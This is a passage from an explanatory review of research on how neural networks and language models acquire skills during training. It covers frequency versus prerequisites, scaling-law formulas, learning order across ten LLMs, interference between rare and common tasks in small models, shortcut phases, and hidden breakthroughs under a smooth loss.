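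To represent such dependencies in the Resource model, they multiply a skill's learning rate by a factor that depends on how well the network has learned the prerequisites. In one simulation, skill 2 required skill 1, and skill 3 required skill 2. The model learned them in that order, although skill 3 was the most frequent and skill 1 the rarest. Given the frequencies and the dependencies, the Resource model can predict the course of training. Inferring the dependencies from training curves is much harder, and they leave it as a goal for future work.

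A skill can be practically impossible to learn without its prerequisites. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used four simple tasks, each the parity of 4 bits out of 64, and a composite task, the parity of all 16 of those bits. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of the five tasks, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 learned it from the mixture, and they took much longer.

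This result contradicts the simplest frequency-based prediction, that a model learns a skill once the training set contains enough examples of it. The networks learned the composite task when it made up 20% of the training data but not when it made up 100%. A developer who filtered a training set down to the relevant text could run into the same problem. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

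### Frequency and difficulty in one formula

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and prerequisites. They approximate the time a network needs to learn a skill as

time ∝ κ/p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. Learning to compute x^8 directly is hard, for example, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives the same result.

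Suppose a basic skill has difficulty 1, and an advanced skill has difficulty 3 without the basic skill and 1 with it. If the two are equally common, the network learns the basic skill first. If the advanced skill is five times as common, learning it directly takes 3/5 as long as learning the basic skill, so the network learns it first. A prerequisite in this sense makes a skill easier to learn but is not always necessary.

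Minniti and colleagues observed this reversal in a small network. Each advanced task combined the answer to a basic task with one further parity. When the advanced tasks were 1.1 times as common as the basic ones, the network learned the basic tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the advanced tasks first, apparently by a direct route. In a separate test with 64 independent and equally difficult parity tasks, frequency predicted the learning order well, though not perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

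The formula also relaxes the quanta model's assumption that all skills are equally hard. If the k-th skill needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ, the data exponent becomes α/(1 + α + δ). If later skills need fewer examples because they reuse earlier ones, δ is negative and the data exponent rises, reaching the size exponent at δ = −α. A negative δ could explain why measured data exponents are higher than the quanta model predicts, but nobody has measured δ for language. Minniti and colleagues tested only δ = 0. Their fitted data exponents missed the prediction by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve was fitted.

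They also trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English words and recovered candidate units from its saved checkpoints. They found that the units learned later tended to be rarer. They did not test the theory on natural language.

### The order in ten language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the order in which ten language models learn skills. The models came from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training and recorded when the model's accuracy on each task first exceeded 80%.

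The models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form, and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models, although Crystal's training data contained much more code.

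The agreement depends on the definition of learning. The correlations fell substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. They argue that a weak model can reach such a fraction without being able to do the task. They also placed all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order, which probably raised the correlations, since all the models tend to fail the same tasks.

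In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three they learned it before both. Much of this pattern would appear even if learning the parts did not help a model learn the composite. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on the parts first. The 22 exceptions also show that a model need not learn a task through the steps a researcher used to build it.

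The order was also partly visible in the models' internal representations. For each task, Liu, Sun and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over prompts that it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, so the researchers could estimate a composite task's curve from those of similar tasks, with R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points in accuracy. When they used only simple tasks for the estimate, the average error rose by 13.5 points. The method cannot yet forecast new abilities, because it needs activations from a model that can already do the task.

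Early training can change when skills appear. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on artificial symbol sequences, then on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One model started with formal logic and another with nested brackets. Both ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07, but the first averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks and the second 80.3%. The model that started with logic reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained only on the web text. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 17 tasks were ones that at least one of the models trained first on symbol sequences had learned.

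*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports narrower effects from changing the order of the training text itself, in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. One ordering raised accuracy on a type of question by about 9 points on average, but not in the largest model. Another lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Most other grammatical abilities changed little.

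### Why small models miss rare skills

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a billion-parameter model trained on unlimited data would still have more than twice the reducible loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The larger model must therefore have learned something that the smaller one never would. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that this is mainly rare and complex tasks.

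Their theory uses a mixture of regression tasks, each with its own list of features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength, which is the variance it explains within the task. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose that one task makes up 10% of the data and another 1%, and that the strength of the j-th feature is 1/j² in both:

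| Feature | Utility | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.100 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.025 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.011 | 3 |
| Rare task, first | 0.010 | 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.006 | 5 |

A wider network starts learning the rare task before it finishes learning the common one, and it improves on each task in several steps. This account is close to the spectral theory of random features, with each mode assigned to a task. It therefore predicts which tasks a network of a given width can do, but only if we know the tasks and their features.

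The theory also explains why a small network fails at a rare task that it has the capacity to represent. The network learns a little from each batch that contains the task, but updates for common tasks overwrite that progress before the next example arrives. A wider network has already learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and it keeps its progress on the rare task.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, one based on comparing tokens according to a hidden order and the other on modular addition, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and the models learned more frequent tasks first. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches worked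 less well than inserting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

The gradients in the task's most important neurons showed the predicted interference. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pointed along or against the direction needed for the task, but in a model with a billion parameters they were almost at right angles to it. The number of examples needed to learn a skill therefore depends on model size and on how the examples are spaced, whereas the quanta model uses one fixed threshold. The experiments did not include models above 4 billion parameters or extremely rare tasks.

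### Shortcuts before the correct method

A model can also pass through several ways of answering the same question. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, varying the amount of text that stated such comparisons, and used a regression to find what best predicted the models' answers.

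At first, the models chose the country that the training text mentioned more often. Later they favored whichever country came first, or last, in the question. Some of them learned to compare the areas only after that. When comparisons made up 0.01% of the text, the models never reached this last phase. At 0.1% they began to reach it after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% they began to reach it within 1,000 steps, without going through the position phase. Since the total amount of text was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the models need a minimum share of comparisons in the text or a minimum number of them.

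Making all countries about equally common in the text weakened the first shortcut and made the correct method appear earlier. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained without added comparisons, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. These shortcuts complicate any measured order of skills because larger countries tend to get more mentions, so a model that knows nothing about area can still score above chance.

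### Does frequency or do prerequisites set the order?

A skill's frequency and its prerequisites both affect when a model learns it, but the evidence for frequency in language models is stronger. Huang and colleagues changed only the frequency of a task and saw the learning time change. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that models learned composite tasks after their parts, which is consistent with a role for prerequisites, but they did not measure how often each task appeared in the training text. Simple operations are probably also more common, so frequency alone might produce much of the same order. The clear demonstrations that one skill helps a network learn another come from small networks trained on parity problems.

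Researchers could separate the two causes by extending the method of Huang and colleagues. They could insert two artificial tasks and a combination of them into ordinary training text, each at a chosen frequency, then repeat the training without the two simpler tasks. If the combination took much longer to appear at the same frequency, learning it would depend on the simpler tasks. The experiment would also show whether Nayak and Varshney are too strict in assuming that a skill is impossible without its prerequisites.

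### Sudden changes beneath a smooth loss

The order in which a model learns skills does not show whether it learns each one suddenly. Liu, Sun and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints spread across a trillion tokens, so they could see when accuracy crossed a threshold but not how abruptly a skill formed between checkpoints.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each token separately, which removes the averaging over text. They then divided each token's change in loss among different directions in the space of parameters:

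change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss × distance moved) + a correction for curvature

They chose directions in which the average loss curved most strongly and grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. If each skill uses its own direction, the method can separate several skills that help predict the same token.

They first tried it on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the group with the largest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction raised this to 97%. About 36% of the new groups changed suddenly after the average loss leveled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

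In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with a shared grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Their loss changed suddenly along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly. This supports the idea that smooth learning can contain discrete events. But a test measures only the combined effect of all directions, so an ability that depends on such an event may still improve gradually. The result also depends on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question.

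The opposite pattern also occurs. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained separate transformers on ten problems, including binary addition and finding paths in a graph. On six of them, the loss barely moved over a wide range of training compute and then dropped sharply. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations showed that useful intermediate results, such as the carry in 16-bit addition, had formed before the drop. Erasing the carry from a trained model raised the loss from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. The models did not always learn the intermediate results in the order in which a standard algorithm computes them.

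A model's test score can therefore jump after a long period of hidden progress, or improve smoothly while the model changes suddenly inside. There is good evidence that models learn parity and some other algorithmic tasks in discrete steps. For natural text, the direct evidence here comes from a model with 40 million parameters. The measurements on models with billions of parameters show that skills are learned in a fairly stable order, but not that they are discrete units.
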